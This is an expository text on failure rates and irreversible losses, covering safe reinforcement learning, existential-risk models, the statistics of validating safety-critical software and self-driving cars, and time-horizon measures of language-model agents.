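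The temperature or lane-keeping controller from the earlier sections, with limits at five standard deviations ($5s$), first fails after about 19 hours on average. But if going past $5s$ does no lasting harm, it keeps working and spends only about 18 seconds a year outside its limits, an availability of 99.99994%. Even from $7s$, it is back inside in about a third of a second. If there is a point of no return at $8s$, such as a cliff edge beside a road, the controller reaches it about once in 390,000 years. Treating every crossing of $5s$ as fatal would therefore make the system seem hopeless, while looking only at availability would miss the danger at $8s$.

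The safety rules used in learning programs can fail to distinguish failures that can be repaired from those that cannot. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach, in which the program maximises reward while keeping the expected total of some cost below a cap. Suppose the cost is 1 for every step a walking robot spends outside its safe set, and each run has 1,000 steps. One robot stumbles ten times in every run and recovers after a single step each time. Another never stumbles, but in 2% of runs it falls halfway through and lies there for the remaining 500 steps. Both have an expected cost of 10, so a cap on expected cost either permits both or rules out both.

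A 1% cap on the probability of ever entering the fallen state accepts the robot that stumbles and rejects the one that falls. The designer has to apply this cap to the states from which the robot can't return. A cap on leaving the safe set at all would wrongly penalise the robot that stumbles, because it leaves the safe set in every run. If each run ended when the robot fell, the penalties would stop there, and the expected total penalty for the robot that falls would be only 0.02. Kushwaha and colleagues mention a remedy, which is to send the program to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty.

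### When the first loss is the last

An average over many machines describes what happens to a fleet, where one loss leaves the others running. Suppose running the machines faster raises output by 10% but also raises each machine's yearly chance of being destroyed from 0.1% to 1.1%. An owner with 1,000 machines gains the output of 100 extra machines and loses about ten more machines a year. This is worthwhile if a replacement costs less than the value of ten years of one machine's output.

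For a single machine that nobody can replace, the same choice reduces expected life from 1,000 years to 91. Even with 10% more output per year, the machine's expected lifetime output falls by nine-tenths. A fleet's owner can offset the loss of one machine against the fleet's gains that year, but losing the only machine also means losing everything it would have produced later. The same is true of a fleet if one cause can destroy every machine at once.

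Learning by trial and error also doesn't work when the only machine fails beyond repair, because its owner discovers the flaw too late to fix it. If there are many copies that fail separately, the owner can learn from the first loss and fix the rest. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can be irreversibly damaged if it exceeds its torque limit even once. Its learning program can't find the limit by exceeding it, so engineers may add a filter that corrects each action before the arm carries it out. The filter has to rely on knowledge from elsewhere, such as a model or tests on other arms.

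### Humanity as a single history

Philosophers who study the long-term future apply the same reasoning to humanity, which has no replacement. Early human extinction would be an existential catastrophe, but Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the term should cover more than extinction. A global dictatorship lasting for the rest of history, or a nuclear war that left a small population at subsistence level forever, could be about as bad. She favours a definition close to "an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future".

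Others define existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential. Greaves points out that if potential means the best future still possible, almost nothing destroys it, because some tiny chance of recovery almost always remains. She counts a global dictatorship as an existential catastrophe even if it has a 1% chance of being overthrown before humans die out. So irreversibility is a matter of degree here, as it is for a controller whose chance of recovery is small but positive.

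A loss can also be very large without being permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people with terrible lives, after which the world returns to normal. The expected loss could equal that of extinction, but a good future would still be possible. She suggests adding a condition of permanence for anyone who wants to exclude such cases, since the realistic dangers would last.

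How much there is to lose depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a model in which every century has the same value $v$ and the same risk $r$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is

$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = v\,\frac{1-r}{r},$$

which is the familiar sum of survival probabilities. It is just below $1/r$ centuries because it counts only the centuries that humanity survives. With a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries. With 0.1%, it is worth 999.

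In the model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth $fv$, whatever the risk is. If the risk is high, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter in the same proportion. Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century. Even a permanent cut from 20% to 2% in every century would raise the future's value only from four centuries to 49. Thorstad also lets later centuries be worth more than earlier ones. If the $n$th century is worth $n^2$ times the present one, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20%, and about 50,000 when it is 0.2%. Pessimism about risk therefore weakens the case that reducing it is astronomically valuable, which is surprising because some people draw that conclusion from the risk being high. Reducing the risk could still be well worth the cost.

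The best reply, in Thorstad's view, is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which new technology makes the risk high until people learn to manage it. If the danger lasts $N$ centuries and the risk then falls to $r_l$ for good, cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth

$$fv\big[1-(1-r)^N\big] + f\,r\,(1-r)^{N-1}\,v\,\frac{1-r_l}{r_l}.$$

The first term is at most one century. The second is the extra chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by the value of that period. The table gives the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut if the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

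| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the reply works only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of getting through two centuries but about a 1 in 70,000 chance of getting through fifty.

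The risk must also stay low. If it fell to 0.01% per century but returned to 20% for one century in every hundred, the expected future after the first dangerous period would be about 480 centuries instead of 10,000. A positive chance of lasting forever requires the risks in all future periods to add up to a finite total, as in a shrinking risk budget.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. Greater wisdom might help, but he sees no trend strong enough. For example, a government of all nations would be responsible for at most about twenty times as many people as the government of a country with 5% of the world's population, so its incentive to reduce risk would be at most about twenty times as large. Economic growth might lead richer societies to spend more on safety, as a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts. But risk in that model comes from consumption, while most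 pessimists attribute it to technology, and the model assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but one prominent estimate puts natural risks this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting one entity in control of the world's risks.

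His critics reply that nobody knows the risk well enough to settle on one value of $r$. *Extinction risk and longtermism* compares an estimate of 0.1% per year with another at least ten times lower. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the expected survival time is 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000. Averaging the two rates first would give only about 1,800 years. As with the mixed batch of good and bad components, the low-risk case accounts for most of the long-term survival.

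This makes removing a fixed amount of risk, such as the risk from one particular danger, more valuable. But cutting the total risk by a tenth is still worth only a tenth of a century, because it has that value for every constant $r$ and so for any mixture of them. Uncertainty about whether the risk will fall helps the pessimist more. Even a 10% chance of the most favourable case in the table would make the same cut worth about 16 centuries.

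A reader commenting on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post about Thorstad's argument, objects that even a risk of 0.01% per century is too high to assume, since it leaves practically no chance of surviving for ten billion years. The reader points out that engineers routinely achieve huge reductions in failure rates, and expects civilisation to be harder to break than an airplane. However, the aviation limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour adds up to a risk of about 0.09% over a century, nine times the rate the reader considers too high. For even a 1% chance of lasting ten billion years, humanity would need an average risk below about one in 20 million per century.

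### Permanent only if nobody acts in time

Many failures become permanent only after a delay. Suppose a company keeps each backup for 30 days and then overwrites it. If staff check the files every 30 days, they can restore any file that gets corrupted. If they check every 60 days, they will find half of the corrupted files too late. So an engineer can't classify file corruption as reversible or irreversible without knowing how quickly someone will notice it.

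Recovery may also depend on people outside the system. Baker and colleagues describe a data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. A backup site across the river took over as planned, but staff couldn't reach it through the chaos in the streets, and eventually it could no longer run unattended. Someone analysing only the two sites' equipment would have counted the loss of the main site as recoverable.

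In a variation on the dictatorship example, Greaves imagines that the regime has secretly used AI to make its rule permanent while the public still hopes to overthrow it. She would date the catastrophe to the takeover, since discovering the truth later makes nothing worse. If resistance could still have succeeded for a few months, early discovery would have mattered a great deal. If people do escape from a regime that had a 99% chance of lasting, she would still call the takeover an existential catastrophe, followed by an equally large piece of good fortune.

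A loss that looks permanent can occasionally be reversed. In 1975 two Soviet probes sent back photographs of the surface of Venus that were too poor to be very useful. About 28 years later, as Baker and colleagues recount, an American scientist used modern image processing to bring out far more detail. Nobody in 1975 could have counted on this, and it was possible only because the data had been kept.

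## How much evidence a claimed failure rate needs

When nobody can undo a failure, engineers can't measure its rate by waiting for it to happen a few times. Their evidence has to come from operation without failures, and a short calculation shows how much they need. A system with a constant failure rate $\lambda$ has a chance $e^{-\lambda t}$ of running for $t$ hours without failing. If a rate would make this chance less than 5%, a clean record of $t$ hours is good evidence against it. The highest rate that survives this test satisfies $e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05$, so

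$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{\ln 20}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t}.$$

This is the 95% upper confidence limit. A system with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the limit is $4.6/t$.

To support the aviation limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour with 95% confidence, an engineer needs $3 \times 10^9$ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of testing a single copy. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

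To be likely to pass such a test, a system must also have a true failure rate well below the claimed one. If the true rate is exactly $10^{-9}$, the system has only a 5% chance of running the whole test without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate must be about 28 times lower. One failure needn't end the test. It raises the limit from $3.0/t$ to $4.7/t$, and running the test 58% longer brings the limit back down. But this applies only if the software stays the same. If engineers fix the fault, they have a new program, and the old hours count only if they can show that the fix did no harm.

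### Butler and Finelli's argument

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish such low failure rates. Their main example is a system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean life is about $10^{10}$ hours, ten times what the aviation limit implies.

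| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is weak evidence about the rate. Suppose the testers want to distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often, with a 5% chance of rejecting the good system and a 1% chance of accepting the bad one. They would have to wait for the third failure, which takes 342 years on average with 10,000 copies. If they were willing to reject more good systems, they could accept any system that ran for 52 years without a failure, but a good one would pass only 63% of the time.

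The testing time also depends on how often the software acts. A flight-control program may process ten inputs a second. If a program instead acts once a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Testing is therefore much more promising for an emergency shutdown system than for a flight-control system.

Engineers usually fix faults as they find them, and reliability growth models extrapolate the resulting improvement. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix cuts the failure rate about fourfold, so 23 fixes would meet the target. But the 23rd bug causes a failure so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment,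 finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Testing finds the most troublesome bugs first, so each further improvement takes longer. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Reliability growth models also usually assume that every fix works, although a fix can introduce a new and worse fault.

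### Programs written by separate teams

Another way to reach a low rate is to have three teams write the same program and let the majority decide each output. Suppose each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about $3 \times (10^{-6})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}$. With one run per second, the system's failure rate is about $10^{-8}$ per hour, and engineers only need to test each version enough to establish its one-in-a-million rate. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

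Tests can't easily show which case applies. In another of their examples, each version fails at $10^{-5}$ per hour, so independent versions would fail together at around $10^{-10}$. If they actually fail together at $10^{-7}$, a hundred-year test has only about an 8% chance of revealing a joint failure. Experiments with unreliable programs can show that independence is false, but not that it holds for very reliable ones.

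The best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, compared 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis of independence with 99% confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites a later analysis of the same data, in which a vote among three versions was still five to nine times more reliable than a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same average rate, the vote would have been nearly 500 times more reliable.

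Teams can work separately and still produce programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder for everyone. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 system* traces this explanation to theoretical work from the 1980s. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input, and let $p$ be its average over all inputs. Two separately written versions both fail on a random input with probability

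$$E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \text{Var}(\theta),$$

which equals $p^2$ only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs each defeat one version in ten, while the rest defeat none. Then $p$ is 0.001, and independence predicts joint failures on one input in a million. The true figure is one in 10,000.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

The $3/t$ rule gives a limit on the failure rate, but an operator may want to know the chance that the system will survive the next $t$ hours. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose the engineer begins by treating all rates as equally plausible. After $t_0$ failure-free hours, the belief in each rate $\lambda$ is proportional to $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is the average of $e^{-\lambda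 t}$ over these beliefs:

$$P(T > t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For 99% confidence that it will survive a mission, the engineer needs to have seen it run without failure for 99 times the length of the mission.

Treating every rate as equally plausible is only one way to represent ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini also give a more general formula,

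$$P(T > t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a,$$

where $a$ and $b$ describe the engineer's starting beliefs. The even chance comes from setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Setting $a$ to 1/2 instead would raise it to 71%. This is a small difference when the available test is thousands or millions of times too short. An engineer who wants a median life of a million hours, and can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

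### Evidence from development and proof

A strong starting belief could come from the way the software was developed. Daniels and Tudor reject most attempts to assign failure rates to software, and argue that nearly 30 years of service show that the aviation software standard DO-178 works. *Letter to the Editor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) agrees that some critical aircraft systems have an extraordinarily impressive record, but points out that appealing to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, estimates that the critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 have demonstrated a rate of about $10^{-8}$ per hour over hundreds of millions of hours. That estimate fits the $3/t$ rule, but the hours were accumulated after the aircraft entered service.

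To use this record for a new program, an engineer needs to know how often the same development method has succeeded. If it has produced $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, and the engineer initially considered all success rates equally likely, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes give 92%, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes. A program counts as a success only if it achieved the required failure rate, and establishing that takes a huge number of operating hours.

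A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification can rule out whole classes of error without any testing. The proof may still contain a mistake, and the specification may describe the world wrongly. In principle an engineer could assign a probability to each. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 review of progress since their original paper, complains that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

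Such evidence can still be useful when the target is modest. The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain has a software system that shuts it down in an emergency. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant, including a simpler backup system without software, found that one in 1,000 was enough. The regulators accepted that the software met this target based on its development process and analysis of the program, and statistical tests later supported the claim with high confidence. By the $4.6/t$ rule, about 4,600 representative demands without a failure give 99% confidence in a rate below one in 1,000.

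### Counting doubt conservatively

Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000, but can't say anything more precise. Bishop and colleagues calculate the worst failure probability consistent with this belief. In the worst case, there is a 99% chance that the system fails exactly once in 2,000 demands and a 1% chance that it fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

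$$0.99 \times 0.0005 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.0105,$$

which is 21 times the rate the expert believes in. Almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. For the same reason, an expert who wants to treat one in 1,000 as a safe upper figure needs 99.91% confidence in one in 10,000.

A few tests lower the worst case sharply because they rule out a system that fails most of the time. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case falls from 0.0105 to 0.00057. But more testing can never bring it below the 0.0005 that the expert started with, because the worst case assumes that the system is no better than that.

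The limit disappears if the expert allows some chance that the software has no faults. Suppose the expert's 99% confidence includes a 90% probability that the program has no faults. After 5,000 successful demands, the worst-case failure probability is about 1 in 220,000, more than 100 times below the original figure. A $3/t$ calculation from the tests alone would give about 1 in 1,700.

Confidence that a program is perfect is particularly valuable for long-lived systems. Someone who is 99% sure that a program has no faults can be at least 99% sure that no software fault will ever cause a failure, however many copies run and for however long. For simple programs, thorough proofs could justify some confidence of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini regard good development practice as evidence that a program may be perfect, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. In *Conservative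 Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues try to base the probability of perfection on the operating records of similar earlier systems, but 99% confidence would require records from many such systems.

Perfection can also help with redundancy. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with a complex main channel and a very simple backup that can bring the system to a safe state. If the main channel fails on a fraction $p_A$ of demands, and the backup has a probability $p_B$ of containing any fault, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most $p_Ap_B$. Multiplying is sounder here than for two fallible programs because $p_B$ covers any fault in the backup, so it doesn't matter whether the two channels tend to fail on the same demands.

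An assessor may still be wrong about both channels for the same reason, such as a misunderstood requirement. The example allows a probability $C$ of $10^{-5}$ for such a common cause and $10^{-3}$ for each of the other two:

$$C + (1-C)\,p_Ap_B \approx 10^{-5} + 10^{-6} = 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Making either channel better would reduce the total by at most 9%.

### Operating hours from earlier use

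Manufacturers often want to reuse software that has run for a long time without trouble. The IEC 61508 standard has an annex on calculating a failure rate from such experience. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) warn that many developers just "put in the numbers".

Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a client who wants to use an operating system in a function at safety integrity level 3, which requires fewer than $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour. The client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. The $3/t$ rule requires only 30 million for 95% confidence. The standard's table, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, requires 300 million because it uses the lower edge of the range for that level. But Ladkin and Littlewood's more basic objection is that the logged hours may not be evidence about the new use at all.

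The calculation treats past and future inputs as random draws from the same source. An operating system carries information over from one moment to the next, so everything it receives between starting up and shutting down counts as a single input. Such a long sequence will almost never occur twice. Their conditions for valid use therefore include these:

- The new use must have exactly the same distribution of inputs as the old one.
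- Someone must have noticed and recorded every failure.
- The chance of failure must stay constant, and nothing left over from one run may affect the next.

They insist that "identical" in the first condition be taken literally. In one example, an unusual combination of inputs puts a program into maintenance mode, where it stops doing its job. The old users never entered that combination, but the new ones occasionally do. In another, developers assured assessors that their program didn't depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

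The new inputs can differ slightly from the old ones, but the difference has to be as small as the failure probability the engineer is claiming. If a fraction $q$ of the new inputs is of a kind that the old record didn't cover, the chance of failure per input can rise by as much as $q$. A one-in-a-million difference could therefore invalidate a claim of one failure in ten million inputs.

Daniels and Tudor give an example of how the passage of time can break the conditions the statistics depend on. A program that mishandles 29 February, and starts running on 1 March 2016, will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. A million copies would accumulate 35 billion hours, apparently proving a rate below $10^{-10}$ per hour, and would then all fail together. Littlewood and Strigini reply that leaving some of the dates on which the program will run out of the test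 is a textbook mistake, not a reason to give up statistics. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise answers that the examples break the rules for using the model. Both sides are right in a sense, since the mathematics is sound when its conditions hold, and an engineer who knew about the leap-year fault wouldn't need the test to find it.

The conditions are easier to meet for a reactor's shutdown system. Demands are rare, and the system can return to the same starting state after each one, so the result of one demand is little help in predicting the result of the next.

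### Simulating rare events

Computers can run many copies of a program faster than real time. They can also make rare failures more common in a simulation and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a system fails when a disturbance with a bell-curve distribution exceeds six standard deviations, which happens about once in a billion trials. The engineer can centre the simulated bell curve at six standard deviations, so that about half the trials fail, and give each failure a weight equal to its true probability density divided by its density in the shifted simulation. With 10,000 trials, this estimates the failure probability to within about 3%. Plain simulation would need over a trillion trials for the same precision.

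The method solves the shortage of trials but doesn't correct errors in the model, including any mistake about the strength of the disturbances. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about testing software on simulated hardware. As longer tests become feasible, the main doubt shifts to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers can detect wrong ones.

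Even a small doubt about whether the simulator covers every danger limits how low a failure rate one can claim. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a danger that causes a failure every 100,000 hours on average. The expected failure rate is then at least $10^{-7}$ per hour, a hundred times the aviation limit, no matter how long the simulator runs without a failure.

### Targets for automated driving

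Human drivers are a natural benchmark for self-driving cars. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), by Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and the driving-technology company Mobileye, starts from official figures for German motorways. In 2019, drivers covered 252.8 billion kilometres there and caused 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries. At an average speed of 100 km/h, that is one such accident per 130,000 hours. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues suggest that an automated car should be 10 to 100 times better than a human driver, which gives a target MTBF of one million to ten million hours.

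By the $3/t$ rule, demonstrating the lower target takes three million hours of driving without a severe accident, or 300 million kilometres at motorway speed. Demonstrating the higher target takes three billion kilometres. If the software changes, the earlier kilometres may no longer count as evidence.

In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that matching the human average isn't enough, because that average includes drivers who are drunk or texting, and because people also judge drivers by whether they take reckless risks. They would require a car to have a mean time between failures (MTBF) at least as good as the human one and to eliminate unreasonable risks. A car that rarely crashed but ignored a danger any careful driver would notice could meet the MTBF requirement and still take unreasonable risks.

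### From missed objects to collisions

Crashes are rare, but errors in a car's perception system are more common, and engineers can look for them in recorded data. Oboril and colleagues therefore calculate the collision rate from the rate of perception errors. A false alarm may make the car brake without reason. A miss may keep it from braking when it should. Each matters only in certain traffic situations, so

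$$\lambda_{\text{collision}} = \lambda_{\text{false alarm}}\,p_{\text{false alarm}} + \lambda_{\text{miss}}\,p_{\text{miss}},$$

where each $p$ is the share of driving time in which that error would cause a collision. The model leaves out planning errors, on the assumption that a separate set of formal safety rules prevents them.

The team used drone recordings of German motorways to estimate how often a miss would be dangerous. A miss would be dangerous mainly when the car was close behind a slower or braking one.

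| Speed | Share of driving time | Time in which a miss is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

The weighted average is 19.9%, so about one severe miss in five leads to a collision. For an MTBF of a million hours, the perception system may have at most one severe miss per 200,000 hours. By the $3/t$ rule, showing this takes 600,000 hours of representative recordings. This reduces the hours needed only fivefold compared with waiting for crashes, but it doesn't require putting the car on the road.

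To illustrate the method, Oboril and colleagues tested an academic object detector on 1.4 hours of laser-scanner (lidar) data. It had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Counting every frame as a separate error gives about 12 errors per hour and a collision about every 25 minutes. Counting each miss as one error would give a collision about every two hours. With only three misses, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.4 to 6 per hour. Oboril and colleagues expect a commercial system with several kinds of sensor to do much better.

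The model assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent, although heavy rain could cause both. Such a correlation could raise the collision rate at most fivefold, which would happen if every severe miss occurred in a dangerous situation.

More data may not help if the recordings don't represent the roads where the car will drive. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that most image collections aren't random samples of any population, so the usual confidence intervals don't apply to them. They cite image classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers had assembled the new sets in the same way as the originals. A complete record from one place, such as every X-ray a hospital takes in a year, can come closer to a random sample, but it represents only that hospital. Recordings of everything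 a fleet meets on its normal routes would also come closer, but they would represent only those routes.

### Two ways of seeing the road

Mobileye has proposed a way to greatly reduce the data needed. It builds one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, each able to support safe driving alone. According to MacSurfer's *Car safety*, the company reasons that if each system makes a sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, both will err together no more than once in $30{,}000 \times 30{,}000$ hours, or roughly a billion. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says that each system then needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that combines all the sensors from the start. In SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other autonomous car*, the company compares this to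 carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment.

Multiplying hours by hours gives square hours, so the calculation needs a further assumption about how long errors last. It effectively treats each hour as one trial and counts any two errors in the same hour as simultaneous. If the errors are independent and each lasts one second, they overlap only about once in 1.6 trillion hours. The billion-hour figure is therefore cautious if the systems are independent, but its validity depends almost entirely on that assumption.

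Suppose that 1% of each system's errors have a cause that makes both systems fail, such as an object that neither has learned to recognise. Both would then fail together once in three million hours, about 300 times more often than the multiplication predicts.

| Share of errors common to both systems | Mean time between joint errors |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 billion hours |
| 0.01% | 230 million hours |
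| 0.1% | 29 million hours |
| 1% | 3 million hours |
| 10% | 300,000 hours |

Validating the systems separately wouldn't reveal errors they share. Showing that one system errs less than once in 30,000 hours takes about 90,000 hours without an error. If the engineers ran both systems over the same 90,000 hours, and 1% of errors were common to both, they would still have a 97% chance of seeing no joint error.

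Multiplying the two systems' error rates can underestimate how often both err at once, even if no error has a common cause. Suppose all the errors of both systems occur in the 1% of hours with the worst weather, and are independent within those hours. Each system still errs once in 30,000 hours on average, but once in 300 hours of bad weather. Both err in the same hour once in nine million hours, about 100 times as often as the multiplication predicts. Hard inputs have the same effect on separately written programs. Cameras and lidar have different weaknesses, so their difficult hours may overlap less than in this example, but only data from both systems under the same conditions can show how much less.

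Separate systems can be worthwhile even if they are far from independent. If the two systems had 1% of their errors in common, they would make joint errors once in three million hours, compared with once in 30,000 hours for either system alone. That would meet the lower target of a million hours between severe accidents, but not the higher one. But if the car brakes whenever either system detects an obstacle, the false alarms of the two systems add up.

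### What fleet mileage can settle

A fleet of driverless cars on public roads provides the most direct evidence, but that evidence accumulates much faster for some kinds of crash than for others. The table uses round numbers for human drivers. The third column applies the $3/t$ rule to a fleet with no crashes of that kind. The last column assumes a fleet that crashes half as often as human drivers and has exactly the expected number of crashes, six.

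| Crash | Assumed human rate | Miles needed with no crashes | Miles needed at half the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1 per million miles | 3 million | 12 million |
| Serious injury | 1 per 10 million miles | 30 million | 120 million |
| Death | 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million | 1.2 billion |

On these assumptions, 50 million miles would be enough to show clearly that a fleet halves the rate of injury crashes. That distance would be enough to show an improvement in serious injuries only if the fleet's rate were well below half the human rate. It would provide almost no evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have a 61% chance of covering the same distance without a fatal crash. SlashGear reports that Mobileye's target is one accident per 500 million miles, which would take 1.5 billion miles without an accident to demonstrate.

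A fleet that has fewer minor crashes will probably have fewer deaths too, but not necessarily. It might avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault that causes fatal ones. Since minor crashes are far more common, the total number of crashes could fall while deaths rose.

The human benchmark is uncertain too, especially for minor crashes. People often don't report them, whereas a fleet's operator may record every scratch. Oboril and colleagues count only severe accidents because of this underreporting. A fair comparison also needs the same roads, speeds and weather. If the human rate on the fleet's routes were half the assumed average, a fleet that appeared to halve the crash rate would be no safer than the drivers it replaced. One accident may involve several vehicles, so the two rates must also both be per accident or both be per vehicle.

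## Failure rates of language-model agents on long tasks

An AI agent here is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that works through a task in many steps by writing code, searching the web or using other tools. Agents fail often enough that a few hundred tests give a useful estimate of their failure rate on ordinary tasks, whereas driverless cars crash so rarely that measuring their crash rate takes millions of miles.

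The research organisation METR measures the ability of language-model agents by a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed experts on software and reasoning tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The best agent they tested had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that by November 2026 public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling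 about every 3.6 months.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. The 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is then a half-life, and the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. A half-life of 27 human-hours corresponds to a hazard of about 2.6% per human-hour and a mean time to failure of 39 human-hours. Human-hours measure how long the work would take a person, so an agent that works ten times as fast would reach its half-life after running for 2.7 hours.

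Ord suggests that the pattern could arise if a task is a chain of steps, all of which must succeed, and agents seldom recover from a mistake. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for the best agent was 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise in the data. Humans succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would reduce that to 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was over 20%.

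### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he credits Gus Hamilton, who had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, which suggested that the hazard falls as a task goes on. It was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task but nearly the same shape parameter as older ones.

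For a given 50% horizon, an agent with a Weibull shape parameter below 1 succeeds more often on very long tasks and less often on short ones than an agent with a constant hazard. On tasks four times as long as the horizon, an agent would succeed 20% of the time with a shape of 0.6, compared with 6% under a constant hazard.

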